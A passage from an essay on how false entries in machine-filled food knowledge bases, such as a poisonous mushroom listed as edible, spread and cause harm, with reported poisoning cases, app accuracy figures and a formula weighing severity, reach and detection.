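Two things would limit the damage. Supermarkets don't sell fly agarics, so the user would have to pick one, and a search for the Latin name brings up a picture that most people recognise. The same error is more dangerous in an app for foragers. A false entry about ordinary groceries would have no such safeguards. If the ontology listed satay sauce as free of peanuts, a user with an allergy could buy it in any supermarket.

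Correcting a false entry doesn't undo all its effects. Once someone deletes the fly agaric from the ontology, the recommender stops suggesting it, but it remains in saved meal plans, printed shopping lists and other databases that copied the entry.

### How stored errors spread

In 2018, Google's search results listed Nazism among the ideologies of the California Republican Party, an error Google blamed on vandalism of Wikipedia. A person had written that error, and it was crude enough for readers to object. A language model's on-topic false output can also spread from a reference source to other companies' products, and it is much less likely to draw attention.

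Knowledge bases are also used to check the output of other models, so a false entry can make those checks wrong too. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) describes a filter that compares medical statements in a model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph and flags those it cannot find there. The filter caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content. It relies on the graph being correct, just as the programs that compare ChatGPT's statements with DBpedia rely on DBpedia being correct.

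Suppose such a filter used an ontology that listed the fly agaric as edible and included a rule that nothing is both edible and poisonous. The filter would accept a model's false statement that the mushroom is edible, and would flag the correct statement that it is poisonous because that contradicts the ontology.

Copying can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a knowledge base is reliable enough that finding a claim in it multiplies the odds of the claim being true by 9. Starting from even odds, one source gives 9 to 1, and a second, independent source of the same quality gives 81 to 1. If the second source copied the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1, but a program that only counts sources will still calculate 81 to 1. This is why the truth check that Shami and colleagues built discards pages from a knowledge base's own sources.

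Invented references spread through the scholarly record in a similar way. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a paper that doesn't exist can get its own entry. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted the year before. The affected papers were about 1 per cent of those it scanned. Expert reviewers had read these papers, but reviewers rarely look up every reference, and an invented one usually has a plausible title and authors.

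Books can also contain errors. In 2023, mycologists warned about foraging guides on Amazon that appeared to be machine-written. They advised buying only from known authors and foragers (Fortune, 2023). Amazon responded to the influx of reportedly AI-generated books by limiting how many titles one person could self-publish per day, according to Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group. A truth check could mistake such a guide for independent evidence, and if the guide lists a poisonous species as edible, the check can confirm a model's error.

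Many knowledge bases depend on Wikipedia, whose English edition has prohibited editors since March 2026 from using language models to write or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them for basic copy-editing of their own text and, under conditions, for translation. Other language editions make their own rules. Wikidata has long required bot operators to get approval before making automated edits. This approval covers a whole task, so it offers some protection against bulk imports of model output but does not establish that any single statement is true. Both sites also depend on volunteers to notice violations, and an on-topic false statement with a reference attached is hard to notice.

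### Poisonings after advice from AI tools

People have fallen ill after an AI tool told them that a poisonous mushroom was safe. Most cases involve a photograph, and the rest direct advice. They show the harm such a false statement can do, but none of the reports traces the error to a knowledge base that a language model had filled.

In November 2026, French specialists in toxicovigilance, the monitoring of poisonings, warned of a jump in mushroom cases. They suspect that people had used AI to identify the species (Yang, 2026, *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*). The sharpest rise on record was in the south-west, where the Bordeaux poison centre counted 211 cases in October 2026, compared with 74 a year earlier (Leduc, 2026, *Cueillette de champignons*). Magali Labadie, who heads the centre's service, wants people to stop using AI software to approve what they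 have picked. The national health and food safety agency, ANSES, reported 700 cases across France between the start of September and 21 October (Landais, 2026, *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre*).

The figures are not enough to support Leduc's headline, which attributes the surge to AI. Mushrooms are more plentiful in some autumns than in others, and a good year brings out more pickers, who make more mistakes in total. Nobody has published how many of the 211 people had used an app, and that number would mean little without knowing how many pickers use apps in general. If 40 per cent of the poisoned pickers and 40 per cent of all pickers had used an app, the figures would not suggest that apps raised the risk.

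The official statements are more cautious. Service-Public, the French government's information site, reports that poison centres have found *some* cases in which a phone app's wrong identification contributed to the confusion between species. ANSES advises people to pick only mushrooms they know very well and, if they have the slightest doubt, to have a specialist check them before eating any. Leduc quotes the agency as also advising against eating a mushroom identified by a phone app, because of the high risk of error.

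Mushroom poisoning was common long before chatbots. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that poison centres in mainland France recorded 10,625 cases between 2010 and 2017, or about 1,330 a year. About 30 cases a year were severe and 3 were fatal. The mushrooms came from a shop in 7.2 per cent of cases. In the Australian state of Victoria, nearly half of the more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025 concerned children under five, who are unlikely to have used an app to identify them.

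Individual Chinese cases show the link to AI more directly. In July 2026, a family of three in Guizhou province fell ill after eating wild mushrooms that an AI tool had identified as non-toxic, according to 央视新闻's *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. A man in Zhejiang province went into intensive care with acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown after AI had similarly judged his mushrooms safe, according to 杭州辟谣's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), an article by fact-checkers in Hangzhou. Neither report reproduces the AI tool's full answer, so it is unclear whether it included a warning.

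In June 2026, advice not to trust mushroom identifications by Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, became a trending topic in China. *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒* (董, 2026), a commentary in the *Zhejiang Daily*, reports how Li Liang, a vice-president of the Douyin Group, responded to an account of a user poisoned after such an error. Li reminded users that AI is still developing and that its answers on matters of personal safety are for reference only. That is sound advice for someone reading a chat, but a program that reads "edible" in a database gets the word without the warning.

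The fact-checkers in Hangzhou also describe a case in which AI helped. A woman in Hong Kong noticed an unfamiliar little crab in a dish of cooked seafood and asked an AI tool what it was. The tool identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw the dish away.

In the case most like Gemma's, which involved no photo, a member of a Facebook group for foragers asked a chatbot called FungiFriend how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*. People once considered this species edible, but it accumulates arsenic and has caused at least one death. 404 Media, an American technology news site, reports that the chatbot called it "edible but rare" and described cooking methods. The answer was on-topic and false, and older texts that treat the species as food may well have contributed to it. The member seems to have been testing the chatbot, and there is no report that anyone ate the mushroom.

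### Two places for an error to enter

According to the CCTV report, photo identification software usually picks a species by finding the labelled pictures that most resemble the user's photo. It then looks up whether that species is poisonous. The cases above are generally attributed to the first step, but the second relies on stored facts and can also go wrong.

A false stored entry affects users differently from a recognition error. Suppose that 1,000 people photograph a fly agaric, and the software recognises it 90 per cent of the time. If the stored entry is "poisonous", 900 people get the right warning, and the other 100 get the entry for some other species. If the entry is "edible", those 900 people all get dangerous advice, and better recognition would increase their number. Recognition errors also vary with the light and the angle, so a second photo may expose them, whereas the stored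 entry gives the same false answer every time.

Apps are still poor at identifying mushrooms. In a 2023 comparison, they identified poisonous mushrooms correctly 30 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the app, according to a summary by the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology. A newer study in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on more than 100 photos of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times reports. One result identified a mushroom as an apple, an error that users are unlikely to act on.

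Quesma's test with bare Latin names used 1,040 photos of 55 species. Most of the wrong answers were harmless, such as mistaking one edible bolete for another. But even the best models, Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, named an edible species for about 12 per cent of the poisonous mushrooms, and Qwen3.8 27B did so for over a third. The table shows five of the species.

| Species shown | Status in the test | Named correctly | Mistaken for another, edible species |
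|---|---|---|---|
| Hornbeam bolete | Edible | 9% | 73% |
| False saffron milkcap | Edible | 29% | 48% |
| Parasol mushroom | Edible | 82% | 10% |
| Death cap | Deadly | 46% | 17% |
| Fool's funnel | Deadly | 30% | 49% |

The models were least accurate on the hornbeam bolete, with only 9 per cent of answers correct, but most of the wrong answers would do little harm because they replace one edible mushroom with another. The models identified the death cap correctly five times as often, yet 17 per cent of their answers about it could kill someone.

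Even experts often need more than a single photo, as Quesma points out, so these figures partly reflect the difficulty of the task. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The yellow knight is on both Poland's official list of mushrooms that may be sold and the list of deadly species that Quesma used. A program that merged the two lists would store it as both approved for sale and deadly.

### Severity, reach and the chance of going unnoticed

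The danger of a false entry depends on how much harm it does to a person who acts on it (severity), how many people would act on it if they noticed nothing wrong (reach), and how likely each of them is to miss the error. With s for severity, r for reach and u for the chance that a person doesn't notice, the danger of a whole knowledge base is the sum over its false entries:

D = Σ s × r × u.

Accuracy depends only on the number of entries in this sum, not on their content. The following example, with invented numbers, compares two food databases of 1,000 entries each. The unit of severity is one spoilt dinner, and a poisoning has severity s.

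| | Database A | Database B |
|---|---|---|
| False entries | 50 wrong herbs | 1 poisonous mushroom |
| Accuracy | 95% | 99.9% |
| Severity of each error | 1 | s |
| People a year who would act on each | 1,000 | 20 |
| Chance that a person misses the error | 50% | 90% |
| Danger | 50 × 1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 25,000 | s × 20 × 0.9 = 18s |

Database B has one-fiftieth as many errors, but it is more dangerous if a poisoning is worse than about 1,400 spoilt dinners (25,000/18). Most people would say that it is. Whoever uses the formula has to choose the weights openly, whereas an accuracy figure gives every error the same weight without anyone having decided that it should. Even Ciatto and colleagues, who consider a wrong class more serious than one that is too broad, count the two equally.

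The chance of going unnoticed matters even more if users can report mistakes. Suppose that the first person to notice an error reports it and someone deletes the entry at once. The expected number of people who act on it before then is

u + u² + u³ + … + uʳ,

because the k-th person is misled only if the first k people all miss the error. For a wrong herb, with u = 0.5, the sum is about 1, so the 50 wrong herbs spoil about 50 dinners in all. For the mushroom, with u = 0.9 and r = 20, it is about 7.9. Database B is now the more dangerous one if a poisoning is worse than just 6 spoilt dinners (50/7.9). Reporting makes both databases safer, but it removes the obvious errors first and leaves the plausible ones in place longest. A database that has had many corrections from users can therefore be more accurate than before and still contain most of its original danger.

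Actual poisonings show the same gap between number and severity. In China, mushrooms poisoned more than 2,100 people in 2025, the most in six years, but deaths were the lowest in that period (Whitworth, 2026, *China records spike in mushroom poisoning cases*). In France, only about 2 per cent of the cases between 2010 and 2017 were severe. More than half of those French cases involved a meal that poisoned at least two people, so one wrong name can harm everyone who shares the meal.

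False alarms also cause harm. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that since the summer of 2026, thousands of people have called French poison centres after a quick AI search frightened them, often about something as minor as eating mould. The calls have overloaded the switchboards and exhausted the staff, which could delay help for someone who has eaten a death cap. A knowledge base that labelled every wild mushroom as poisonous would never kill anyone directly, but it would add to these calls, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

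### Why many errors are tolerable

Most false entries in a food database will never hurt anyone. Checking every entry as carefully as one about a deadly mushroom would take more effort than the errors justify, and a project that required it might never produce a usable database. People who object to machine-filled knowledge bases because of one false entry about a mushroom are judging them by their worst entry.

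Even serious errors can be acceptable in some uses. A developer who needs 500 plausible recipes to test whether a search page loads quickly doesn't need them to be safe to eat. A chef who wants ideas will reject the bad ones. Ciatto and colleagues similarly write that hallucinations may be critical if inexperienced users are looking for information, but tolerable if the aim is to generate data.

The distinction is reasonable for data that no other system uses. In their own project, however, the generated data were meant for a food recommender, whose users are mostly inexperienced and looking for information. An error that was tolerable when KGFiller stored it would have become critical when the recommender used it, even though nobody had changed the entry.

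Whether an error is tolerable therefore depends on who uses the entry next, which the person storing it often can't know. One practical precaution is to record with each entry which model produced it, when, and whether anyone has checked it. A test database could then include every entry, while a diet coach could ignore unchecked entries about wild mushrooms. KGFiller already saves most of this information in its history of queries and replies, so adding it to the ontology would take little extra work. The programs that read the ontology would still have to be written to use this information.
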